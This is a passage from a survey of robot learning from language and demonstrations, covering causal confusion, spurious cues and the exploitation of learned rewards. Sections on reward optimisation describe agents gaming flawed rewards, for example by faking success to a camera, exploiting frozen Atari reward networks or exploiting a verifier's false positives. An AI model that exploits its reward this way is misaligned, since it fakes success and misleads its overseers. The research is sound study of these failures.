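Players with no teacher also averaged 59, so messages didn't improve the average score when teachers couldn't see what the learner saw. Those teachers resorted to remarks like "top left corner is the best", which didn't help on the next level. When teachers and learners shared a view, language conveyed finer distinctions than demonstrations did. Only learners taught with language in that condition gave the right weight to the most valuable combination of colour and shape, while those who watched demonstrations learned the broader rule that circles are good.

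In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) returned to the question of when and why language outperforms demonstration. Task difficulty seems to be one factor. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) trained artificial teachers and learners and found that demonstrations worked better on easy tasks, but language overtook them on hard ones.

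Robots often perceive little of what their teacher perceives. If a robot arm's state consists of positions and angles, nothing in that state corresponds to "full" in the warning "careful, it's full", although the arm could still copy a slow, level movement.

### Words as a guide to what matters

*Masked IRL*, published at the robotics conference ICRA in 2026, gives the command to the reward network, as in the work by Fu and colleagues. It also uses a language model to identify, from the command, which of the 19 numbers in the state matter. The result is a *mask* m, with mⱼ = 1 if number j matters and 0 if it doesn't. For "stay away from the laptop", a correct mask marks the six numbers for the gripper and laptop positions as relevant and the other 13 as irrelevant.

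Training then penalises the network for reacting to irrelevant numbers. Let s⁽ʲ⁾ be the state s with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to number j. For a command ℓ, the masking loss is the average over demonstrations of

Σₛ Σⱼ (1 − mⱼ) |r(s⁽ʲ⁾ | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|.

If the person is irrelevant and moving them changes the reward from −2.0 to −1.7, that term is 0.3. If the laptop is relevant and moving it has the same effect, the term is 0 because the factor 1 − mⱼ is 0. The full objective adds λ times this loss to the usual maximum entropy loss.

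If each trip in the two-path scene is a single state and the reward is a weighted sum of features, the penalty on an irrelevant feature is λ/2 times the size of its weight, because the random change averages 0.5. This is the usual penalty for favouring sparse rewards, but applied only to features that the teacher's instruction makes irrelevant. "Stay away from the laptop" makes length irrelevant, so w₁ goes to 0 and w₂ to 2.31. Unlike an ordinary sparse penalty, the mask gives the same preference whatever units the features are measured in.

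A simpler design, hard masking, sets the numbers marked irrelevant to zero before they enter the network. It works well when the mask is right. Suppose the language model wrongly marks closeness as irrelevant, and the teacher demonstrates equally often in the original scene and the one with the moved laptop. Together, these demonstrations imply weights of 1.01 and 2.65.

| Treatment of closeness | w₁ | w₂ | Robot's path in the original scene |
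|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 1.01 | 2.65 | Round the laptop |
| Wrong hard mask | 0.57 | 0 | Past the laptop |
| Wrong mask used as a penalty, λ = 0.12 | 0.72 | 1.65 | Round the laptop |

The hard mask removes the laptop from the robot's input, so no number of demonstrations can teach the robot about it. With the penalty, the demonstrations outweigh the mistake, because ignoring the laptop worsens the fit by more than it reduces the penalty. In the example, this fails once λ exceeds 0.36. It also fails for any positive λ if all the demonstrations come from the original scene, because a reward for long trips fits them equally well and incurs no penalty.

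### Working out what "stay away" refers to

Real commands are often incomplete. If the teacher says only "stay away", *Masked IRL* gives a language model the words, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points, and asks it to infer what the teacher meant from how the two paths differ.

| | Shortest path | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal distance to the laptop | 5 cm | 35 cm |
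| Horizontal distance to the person | 60 cm | 55 cm |
| Height above the table | 20 cm | 21 cm |

Only the distance to the laptop has grown much, so the model should return "Stay away from the laptop". The mask and the reward network then use this version of the command. If the person were sitting just behind the laptop, the same detour would increase both distances. Under the prompt's instructions, the model should then return both commands, and training pairs each with the demonstration even if the teacher meant only one.

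The method treats the shortest path as the only alternative the teacher rejected. If the teacher took a wider path just to make room for their elbow, the model will probably still name an object, because the prompt describes the difference between the two paths as a sign of what the user cares about.

### How well masking works

Each simulated preference assigns a weight of 1, −1 or 0 to five features, which are the distances to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. Excluding the case where every weight is 0 leaves 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences. The model was trained on 40 of these and then fine-tuned on 30 others. The main score was how often the learned reward ranked the better of two unseen trajectories higher. A network that took the command as an input but had no masking needed up to 4.7 times as much data to match the masked version.

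Hard masking performed well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. The penalty version outperformed plain conditioning with both kinds of mask.

The test of vague commands covered six preferences, each about a single object. The commands left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"). The language model made 1.12 suggestions on average, and these included the right command 76.4% of the time. The next table compares the resulting masks with the correct ones.

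| Command | Marked numbers that matter | Numbers that matter and are marked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 53% | 91% | 0.67 |
| Clarified | 71% | 88% | 0.78 |
| Clear from the start | 79% | 100% | 0.88 |

Most errors involve keeping something irrelevant, which wastes data but loses no information. Clarifying a command removes many of these errors but also drops slightly more relevant information. The rewards trained on clarified commands performed best on new preferences, but the researchers trained them on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification, so a single round would probably do somewhat worse.

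For the physical robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 assigned preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to choose the best of the recorded test trajectories, and measured regret, the true reward lost by that choice. Compared with plain conditioning, regret was 44.8% lower with masks from the language model and 59.4% lower with perfect masks. Choosing among recordings is easier than planning a new motion, because a planner could exploit errors in the learned reward that the recordings don't expose.

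### Carrying an intention to new objects

A mask does not help when a phone replaces the laptop used in training. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) handles this case without requiring the teacher to say anything. A language model compares the demonstrations with shortest paths and writes down a general intention, such as keeping liquids away from water-sensitive electronics. In a new scene, it matches each object to one from training or labels it a distractor. For example, it treats the phone as a laptop and a fork as a distractor. The original reward function then scores the relabeled scene without retraining.

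On four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects, GIFT picked the better of two trajectories more often than the next best method. The margin was 7% on the two simpler tasks and 20% on packing a bag and filling a drawer. Matching objects by appearance or name led to errors such as treating a toothbrush as a paintbrush.

Amin and colleagues also bound the error that the translation introduces. Let K be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between a new state and the training state that replaces it. If the reward changes smoothly with similarity, at a rate of at most L, the error is at most L times the sum of 1 − K over the trajectory. However, the bound measures error against the learned reward's own score for the new scene, which they consider unreliable. The similarity also depends on the inferred intention, so a wrong intention can lead to a bad choice even when the bound is small.

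*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) lets the user correct the list of features in words. After the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", its method, FLEX, can add a feature for distance to the laptop, widen that feature to cover all electronics, and delete an irrelevant feature for a bowl. It then learns the feature weights from demonstrations. In seven grid-world tests, FLEX earned 91% to 100% of the possible reward, while methods that could only add features fell as low as 59% and those that could only delete them fell as low as 43%.

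In 105 trials of each operation, FLEX made the wrong edit 8.6% of the time when adding, 5.7% when widening and 3.8% when deleting. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would contain at least one error. FLEX also ignores the strength a correction implies, so "stay *even further* away from the laptop" changes nothing if the laptop is already on the list.

### Common sense and the person's own preference

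All three methods rely on a language model's predictions of what people usually want, which may replace what the individual user wants. The FLEX paper acknowledges that such common sense "breaks down for personal or counterintuitive" preferences.

Masked IRL is less exposed to this problem than it may seem, because the mask determines only that the laptop matters, and the demonstrations determine whether to approach or avoid it. Its simulated preferences include carrying the coffee close to the laptop, which a sensible guess would not suggest. Its greater weakness is that it treats a command as complete. If a teacher says "stay away from the laptop" and leaves out the person as too obvious to mention, the mask marks the person as irrelevant and training pushes the person's weight in the reward toward zero. The simulated commands avoided such omissions because they described the features that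 made up the reward. Demonstrations can correct the omission only if the person sits in different places and the teacher visibly steers around them.

The objection is stronger against GIFT and the widening step in FLEX, because they generalize to objects that appear in no demonstration. GIFT prompts the language model to name categories instead of particular objects. Someone who protects one laptop because it is borrowed, but doesn't mind a few drops on their own old phone, will get a robot that avoids both. The data doesn't contradict the broader rule, and GIFT has no way to abstain when uncertain, although asking the user would settle the matter.

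The experiments cannot show how often this happens, because none of them used people's own preferences. GIFT's simulated teachers followed sensible categories such as art supplies and valuables. The 12 participants in the FLEX study typed their own corrections, but the researchers chose the goal, such as keeping coffee away from electronics.

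## When the learner picks up the wrong cue

Suppose a blue mat lies on the table along path B, well away from the laptop. Whenever the teacher goes around the laptop, the cup also passes over the mat. A learner that works from camera images can fit these trips by tracking either the laptop or the mat, and the mat may be easier to pick out because it is large and blue. If someone then moves the mat next to the laptop, a robot that steers by the mat will carry the coffee close to the laptop. Using a command to mask irrelevant inputs works when the state is 19 named numbers, but an image has no separate entry for the mat.

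The mat is an example of a spurious correlation, a pattern in the training data that is unrelated to what the teacher wants. Researchers call a learner's reliance on such patterns *causal confusion*.

### The brake light

The best-known example is a hypothetical in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), in which two identical networks learn to drive by copying a person. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both networks fit the recordings well, but the one that receives the light learns to brake only when the light is already on, and it drives badly.

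A causal diagram, with arrows from cause to effect, shows why:

pedestrian a moment ago → pedestrian now → driver brakes now

pedestrian a moment ago → driver braked a moment ago → light on now

The light does not cause the driver's decision to brake. The light and the braking go together in the recordings because they share a cause, the earlier scene, which statisticians call a confounder. Once the network is driving, the light depends on the network's own braking, so the link between the light and the driver's decision no longer holds. Pedestrians are still a reason to brake, so a policy that brakes for them keeps working.

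Training may favour the light because braking in the recordings can be easier to predict from the light than from pedestrians. Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains ten stops of 20 frames each. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each stop, when the light is still off, and in the first frame afterwards, when it is still on. That makes 20 errors, or 98% accuracy. A rule based on pedestrians might reach only 97%, because distant pedestrians are hard to see. But on the road the light starts off, so a policy that relies on it never brakes and the light never comes on.

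In ordinary supervised learning the light would do no harm, since it would be as reliable in the test images as in the training images. But a policy's actions determine what it observes next, so an extra input can make it worse. De Haan and colleagues cite a driving simulation by Wang and colleagues in which a policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out human driving better than one that didn't (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). When driving, the policy with past positions averaged 6.5 collisions and the other 3.4, though both figures varied widely, and people had to intervene about twice as often. De Haan and colleagues also tested policies on three Atari games with the previous action printed in a corner of the screen. In Pong, this lowered both the cloned policy's error on unseen demonstrations and its score in the game. Checking a policy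 against more demonstrations of the same kind therefore won't reveal the fault.

### Repeating the last action

A policy that receives several recent frames can work out the driver's last action from how the scene changed, even without a brake light. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, describe a car waiting at a red light. The driver brakes in every frame until the light turns green and accelerates in every frame after that. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action matches the driver in every frame but one, but when it controls the car, it never starts moving. They call this the *copycat problem*, and expect it when an expert's actions change slowly and the policy can infer the previous action from its input.

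They looked for it in six simulated control tasks by training a separate network to predict each action from the nine before it. In all six, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's. For a simulated humanoid, the prediction error was 38 times smaller. The clones that were most predictable relative to their experts also tended to earn the smallest share of the experts' reward, and some simulated cheetahs never started to run. This link with low reward suggests that the clones weren't more predictable only because they averaged out the experts' randomness.

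One remedy trains a second network to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features, while training the policy to make that prediction difficult. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs, because the next action is usually similar. The second network therefore also receives the correct next action, so that training doesn't push the policy to discard what the two actions share. This method requires only the demonstrations, but the designer has to know in advance that the previous action is the misleading cue.

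Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) write in *BPP* that most successful robot policies still avoid the problem by using only the current image. That rules out tasks that require memory, such as putting two handfuls of marshmallows in a bowl and then pressing a button. They found that action chunking helps here too. They used a policy's internal features to estimate how many buttons it had pressed so far. When they switched from expert recordings to the policy's own attempts, the error in this estimate grew 7.2-fold if the policy predicted 10 actions at a time, but only 2.9-fold if it predicted 50. Longer chunks probably help because a policy can't predict 50 actions well by repeating the last one.

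Sobol Mark and colleagues then trained the policy to output the number of buttons pressed, which is what it needed to remember. Its counts became more accurate on expert recordings, but on its own attempts their accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%. They conclude that the main obstacle is coverage, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length and experts demonstrate very few of them. On four real tasks, the average success rate was 12.8% with past frames and 14.4% with the current image alone. In the marshmallow task, the policy with past frames sometimes moved the empty gripper to the bowl and opened it.

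### A discriminator that recognises the recording

The same fault can occur in a learned reward, such as the one GAIL's discriminator gives for behaviour that looks like the teacher's. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) gave GAIL 100 human demonstrations of a simulated arm lifting a red block. When two other blocks also lay on the table, the discriminator memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations. It could then identify the robot's attempts from the layout, however well the robot lifted the red block.

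Let D be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an image comes from the teacher. The reward is −ln(1 − D). If D is 0.02 for every image with an unfamiliar layout, a clumsy grasp and a skilful one both earn about 0.02, so the robot can't learn from the reward which is better. The problem gets worse as the robot improves, because its movements become indistinguishable from the teacher's and the discriminator can only tell their images apart by irrelevant details.

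Two further tests support this account. The robot learned much better when it started from layouts taken from the demonstrations. The discriminator also classified 25 newly recorded human demonstrations as the robot's.

Their fix, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each demonstration and each attempt. Hardly anything has happened by then, so any difference between the two sets is irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, training reverses the discriminator's objective on them to make it unlearn the difference. Nobody has to list the irrelevant details. With the extra blocks present, TRAIL reached a reward of about 180 out of 200, compared with about 30 for an otherwise identical version of GAIL. Both methods also relied on random changes to the images' colour, brightness and framing, and without these TRAIL scored about 10. The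 early frames also can't be used to detect a misleading cue that appears later in the task.

### Rewards that pay for the wrong cue

The discriminator's mistake leaves the robot without guidance, because the robot can't change where the blocks were when it started. A mistake about something the robot can change is more dangerous. A policy that has learned the brake-light rule waits for the light before braking, but a robot that maximises a reward for the light being on will press the brake and hold it down.

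Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* how easily such rewards arise from comparisons between trajectories. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the problem "reward confusion". Tien, He and colleagues simulated three tasks with known correct rewards, generated 52,326 error-free comparisons for each, and fitted a neural network to the comparisons using the noisily rational model. A robot then practised with the learned reward.

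| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success after training on learned reward | Success after training on correct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In every task, the bad policy got a higher learned reward than the good one, so poor training of the robot does not explain these failures. In the feeding task, the bad policy scored 277 and the good one 124.

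The feeding robot learned a reward that was correct only in front of the person's face. Let d be the distance in centimetres from the spoon to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The correct reward is −|d|, which falls as the spoon moves away from the mouth in either direction. Nearly all the training trajectories approached from the front, where −d gives the same values, and the robot learned −d instead. With the spoon 10 centimetres behind the mouth, the correct reward is −10, but −d is +10. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

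In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun because fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. Removing the joint angles and speeds from the reward function's inputs greatly improved the result. This didn't help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the distance to the mouth, which the reward function has to include.

Leaving information about the food out of the reward network's input also caused problems. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and success fell from 97% to 4%. A robot trained on the correct reward, also without information about the food, fed the person 99% of the time, so the missing information mattered for learning the reward but not for carrying out the task.

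A program generated all the preferences in the study. Real people would make mistakes, and simulated mistakes made the robots perform worse even though the learned rewards remained highly accurate on new comparisons. Some rewards with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5%.

### Shortcuts in large robot datasets

Large robot policies now learn from recordings pooled from many laboratories, but they can still pick up misleading cues despite that variety. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes. Told to put a spoon on a towel in a simulated scene, all three went for a Coke can instead. The spoon and can tasks come from different parts of the collection, so the policies had apparently picked the task from the look of the scene and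 ignored the instruction.

Each part of the collection contains little visual variety, and the parts hardly overlap. Suppose two laboratories each film their own tasks from their own camera positions, and that cameras and tasks are independent within each laboratory. Xing and colleagues measure how much the camera position reveals about the task on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that it equals

4 / (C + 4),

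where C is the total variety of cameras and tasks within the two laboratories, in bits. With one camera and one task each, C is 0 and the camera reveals the task completely. With four equally common cameras and four equally common tasks each, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third. The camera still reveals which laboratory made the recording, and so which four of the eight tasks are possible. This link disappears only if both laboratories use the same mix of cameras or the same mix of tasks.

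They confirmed the pattern on a real arm. They fine-tuned π0, a large pretrained policy, on one task filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When given the second task's instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first task. Human raters gave it a "shortcut degree" of 0.6, on a scale where 0 means it never falls back on the wrong task. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar swap in simulation with a different policy, which never completed the requested task and had a shortcut degree of 0.73.

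More variety can even make the problem worse. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of simulated viewpoints from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success rate on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero.

Small datasets have the same problem. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a real robot that had to take a book from a shelf. It was supposed to pull the book out vertically if another book lay on top and horizontally otherwise. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both motions, but the horizontal ones usually had a white background. When tested against a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even with a book on top, causing the top book to fall. It succeeded in only 44% of these tests.

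The cue that misleads a policy can also change during a task. In *What Matters, When?*, Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to put an object in a container, using 100 demonstrations with no other objects in view. The policy succeeded 99.7% of the time when the test scenes also had no other objects. The researchers then added objects that matched the target in colour or shape.

| Added to the scene | Picks the right object | Places it correctly, once lifted |
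|---|---|---|
| Three objects of the same colour as the target | 39.2% | 95.5% |
| Two containers of the same shape as the right one | 97.5% | 33.9% |

The policy had evidently found the object mainly by colour and the container mainly by shape. These cues were enough in the demonstrations, where there was nothing to confuse the object or container with. The robot usually finished the task once it had chosen correctly, so its motor skill was intact. Success fell to 14% when a mixture of objects and containers was added. Chavan and colleagues caution that the roles of colour and shape may be specific to the objects they used.

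Removing clutter can harm a robot's performance as much as adding it. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained a simulated two-armed robot to pass a red cube from one hand to the other while six irrelevant cubes lay in fixed positions. The robot succeeded 89% of the time with those cubes present and 23% without them.

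### What each remedy needs

The next table compares remedies for cloned policies. The tasks differ too much for the figures to rank the methods.

| Study | Remedy | What someone has to supply | Success without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Test which inputs to ignore | A score for each practice run | 23%, 82% (simulated) |
| Xing and colleagues | Link the datasets with a third object | New demonstrations from both viewpoints | 20%, 75% (real) |
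| Agia | Drop misleading demonstrations | 25 runs marked as successes or failures | 44%, 84% (real) |
| Sobol Mark and colleagues | Remember only key frames | A description of the important events | 12.8%, 53.6% (real) |
| Chavan and colleagues | Show the policy its target | Outlines of the relevant objects | 14%, 88.5% (simulated) |
| Kim and colleagues | Learn features that ignore the viewpoint | Altered copies of many recordings | 0%, 58% (simulated) |

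The first remedy is an intervention, which means deliberately changing an input to see whether it matters. De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act with any subset of its inputs switched off. The robot then tries different subsets and keeps the one that earns the highest total reward. Thirty inputs have about a billion subsets, but on two easy tasks the search needed only tens of trials because it used a simple model of how much each input contributes. Chen and colleagues applied the idea to a network with 153,600 image features, where the search raised success from 48% with a random subset to 82%. Demonstrations with one to six extra cubes in varied positions gave 91% success, provided that scenes with few cubes were common. With six cubes in every scene, success was only 34%.

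The search needs a score for each run, so someone must already have a reward or judge the results. That is a serious limitation when the demonstrations are meant to reveal the reward. De Haan and colleagues also tried asking the expert what to do in the states where the subsets disagreed most. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands on one task, but it didn't work on the Atari games.

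Better data makes the search unnecessary. The third object in Xing and colleagues' experiment appeared from both viewpoints, so the camera no longer determined the task, and the shortcut degree fell from 0.6 to 0. Generating each scene artificially from the other viewpoint took less work but was less effective, with 55% success. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that too large a share of artificial images makes training unstable, and they propose a way to choose the proportion beforehand.

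Collecting bridging data requires knowing which cue is misleading, but the method Agia used on the bookshelf does not. It estimates how much each demonstration contributed to the robot's successes and failures, then removes the harmful ones, which in this case were mostly horizontal pulls in front of a white background. A rival method trained a classifier to tell failed runs from successful ones and identified the stacked book as the cause of failure. The robot did fail more often with a book on top, but the classifier, like the policy, had relied on a misleading correlation.

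Key frames address the copycat problem by shortening the history the policy receives. About once a second, a vision-language model checks the camera for events that a person has described, such as a handful of marshmallows falling into the bowl. The policy receives only the images of those events and the current image, so it gets almost the same history after a fumbled attempt as after a clean one. The vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer, and it sometimes counts an empty-handed drop as a successful one. With enough demonstrations of one task, a policy given the full history performed as well as one given key frames.

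Chavan and colleagues give the policy cropped pictures of the object and the container, and train it with artificial distractors pasted into the images. The distractors alone raised success from 14% to 64%. In a separate test, replacing the picture of the target with one of a distractor made the robot choose the distractor in 35% to 91% of trials, up from at most 1%. This shows that the picture controls the choice, but someone has to supply the right picture.

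The method by Kim and colleagues needs no such hint when the robot is working, but it may perform less well under ordinary conditions. On a standard set of simulated tasks, its success rate averaged 69% under changes of camera, lighting, background and image noise, compared with 58% for the best competitor. Without those changes, its success rate was 82%, compared with the competitor's 95%.

Fewer of these remedies carry over to learned rewards. When Tien and colleagues penalised the robot for straying from the behaviour in the training data, it performed even worse, because it could exploit errors in the penalty too. Adding one hand-made feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch helped a great deal, although the network already received all the measurements needed to compute it. Tien and colleagues also recommend collecting new comparisons as the robot learns. For the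 feeding robot, a comparison between a spoon at the mouth and a spoon behind the head would contradict the reward of −d, but few, if any, trajectories in the original data put the spoon behind the head.

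## What happens when a robot optimises a learned reward

The feeding robot's reward did well when tested on new comparisons because such a test covers only the situations in the data. Training pushes a robot towards whatever scores highest, just as strongly when that score is too high by mistake as when it is correct. The robot can then spend most of its time in situations that were rare or absent in the test.

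### One false success in a hundred

Suppose a robot has to put a cup on a shelf, and a camera-based reward is meant to give 1 for success and 0 for failure. An attempt can fail in 1,000 ways. The reward is correct for every success and for 990 of the ways to fail, but it is 1 for the other ten, in which the gripper holds the cup in front of the shelf and the cup looks in the camera image as if it is on the shelf. Before training, the robot succeeds in 10% of attempts and fails in each of the 1,000 ways equally often, so only 0.9% of its attempts are failures that get a reward of 1.

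Suppose also that with practice the robot could learn either to place the cup with a 60% success rate, because letting go cleanly is hard, or to hold the cup in front of the shelf with a 95% success rate.

| Policy | Real success | Average learned reward | Attempts scored correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 0.109 | 99.1% |
| Best at placing the cup | 60% | 0.604 | 99.6% |
| Best at holding it up to the camera | 0% | 0.950 | 5% |

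A robot that maximises the learned reward will choose the last policy. The reward function is the same in all three rows, but its accuracy falls from 99% to 5% because the robot's attempts change.

Training does not always get that far. If it only made high-scoring attempts more common, in proportion to how often they occurred at the start, there would still be 0.9 false successes for every 10 real ones, and they would make up about 8% of the final attempts. For language models that earn a reward when a program accepts their answer, some research holds that a model only inherits exploits from the model it started as, while other research holds that training amplifies them. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) tested such models and found more exploitation when the same false positive worked across many prompts. The effect disappeared when each prompt had its own copy of the model. If robots learn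 in a similar way, holding a cup up to the camera is a dangerous exploit, because the same trick works for many cups and shelves.

### Frozen rewards and hidden objects

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. Each agent first imitated an expert's recordings, then practised using rewards from a network fitted to comparisons between 1.7-second clips. An annotator, usually a program that knew the score, kept comparing new clips as the agent practised. The agents did better than imitation alone in seven of the nine games.

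The researchers then froze reward networks from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. This gave no significant improvement in any game, although a finished reward ought to make learning easier. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye*, the new agents did much worse, and their predicted reward rose while their game score collapsed. The networks tracked the score less closely over short intervals than over long ones, which let agents exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting exploitation only with frozen rewards. In the original runs, a bad habit showed up in the clips once it became common, and new comparisons corrected it.

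Human annotators caused a different problem. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the annotator penalised deaths, which the game does not, and the agent became passive. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes earn more reward by dropping the ball and getting an easy hit at the restart. More comparisons of the same kind would not have fixed this, because the networks had learned the preferences the annotators expressed.

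Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, called falsely high scores "reward delusions" and showed how easily they arise when rewards are learned from camera images. They trained their reward networks on correctly scored images from policies at every stage of training, so the images included failures. A simulated walker still earned a high reward for holding a walking pose without moving. An arm meant to lift an object dropped it while the gripper was out of the camera's view, and the score stayed high. In a stacking task, the arm blocked the camera's view of all the objects.

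Using the lowest score from several separately trained networks helped the walker at first, but its performance soon deteriorated because none of the networks was reliable so far from the training data. Xu and Denil instead added a second network that sets the reward to zero in unfamiliar states. If this network simply learned to separate the labelled states from the robot's own, it would repeat GAIL's mistake and reject good attempts along with bad ones. They therefore assume that a share η of the robot's states is familiar. Let L be the average loss from calling a group of states unfamiliar. The part of that loss that comes from truly unfamiliar states is then

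L(robot's states) − η × L(labelled states).

With η = 0.5, the lifting arm did about as well as one trained on the correct reward. But the researchers chose this value after trying several, and it is hard to tell which value works best without a correct reward to check against. In a related test on imitation, the network rejected nearly everything when η was low and accepted nearly everything when it was high.

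Large pretrained models have the same weakness. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a policy trained to assemble a nut with only a vision-language model's scores as its reward. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task, because the model often reported success too early.

One false score can also spoil a reward designed to be cautious. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) rewards a robot only when its estimated progress passes the highest value so far. If the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, the third frame earns 0.8, and the robot then earns nothing more until its estimated progress exceeds 0.9. The method discards any estimate far above the median of its neighbours. This removes isolated errors, but it would miss those caused by an arm that keeps blocking the camera,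 because the neighbouring estimates would be wrong too. The method also uses the model's scores for only the first 200,000 of 50 million training steps, which leaves the policy little time to exploit them.

### RoboReward: making failures out of successes

A reward model can hardly learn to recognise false successes if its training data contain only real successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turn successful recordings into examples of failure by relabelling them with new instructions, or by keeping the original instruction and clipping the video so it ends early. After relabelling, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove might count as partial success at "place pepper in the shelf" or as no progress on "clean the pot on the stove". Each example gets a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met). GPT-5 mini plans the new instructions,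 a smaller model writes them, and GPT-5 mini checks the result. The researchers also added real attempts from RoboArena, a project in which people score robot policies in many locations, bringing the training set to 45,072 examples.

Lee and colleagues chose a five-level score after an experiment on three simulated tasks. They trained three reward models, one to predict success or failure, one to predict progress on a continuous scale, and one to predict progress in five levels, and used each to improve a policy. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's correct success signal, but the learned success labels did much worse. They conclude that progress is easier to learn than success. Error size may also matter, because a wrong success label shifts the reward across its whole range, while being off by one level shifts it by only a quarter of the range.

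In the same tasks, a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts had a correlation of 0.83 with the success of policies trained using that model. This is encouraging, but most of the models compared were snapshots of one network at different points in its training, so the result is weak evidence about models that make different kinds of mistake. The accuracy measure also penalises a 5 given to a failure no more than a 1 given to a success.

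Lee and colleagues then tested 22 vision-language models, including their own two, on 2,831 episodes from 14 types of robot. A human annotator had checked the score of every episode. The table shows the average error, in levels, for some of the models.

| Model | All episodes | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
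| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

GPT-5 mini's second place probably overstates how good it is, because it helped create the artificial failures and the annotators could see its reasoning when they checked the scores. On RoboArena, where people had scored real attempts, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B, the model that RoboReward 8B started from.

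Without the artificial failures, the smaller RoboReward model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450. On RoboArena, however, its error was 0.806 with them and 0.797 without them. The benefit therefore appeared only on the rest of the benchmark, where the failures are also artificial. Lee and colleagues value the wider range of robots and scenes that these examples cover, but the test does not show that the examples help a model recognise real failures.

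Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model that Google DeepMind trained for robotics, made some scoring errors that a person would easily catch. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper missed a drawer's handle and the drawer stayed shut, but only 2 to another attempt that opened the drawer. It also gave 5 to an attempt to put a toy monkey on a towel, although the gripper was still holding the toy in the air.

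The researchers used both models to train a real robot arm on these two tasks and compared them with a person who marked each attempt as a success or failure.

| Source of the reward | Toy on towel | Drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so RoboReward and the person differ by only two trials on the drawer task. The more accurate reward model produced the better policy on both tasks, but two models are too few to establish a pattern.

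### Where people and reward models disagree

In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue that reward models need recordings of real failures. They tested ReWiND, GVL running on GPT-5, and Dopamine (a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict progress) against the scores that RoboArena's evaluators had given to real attempts. For each pair of attempts at the same task, they checked whether the model preferred the same attempt as the evaluator. Random guessing would match the evaluator's preference half the time.

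Agreement was 0.72 to 0.77 for picking and placing. It fell to the low to mid 0.60s for pouring and for turning objects, and to 0.52–0.62 for using tools. In these harder tasks, a good attempt often differs from a bad one more in how carefully the robot moves than in where the objects end up.

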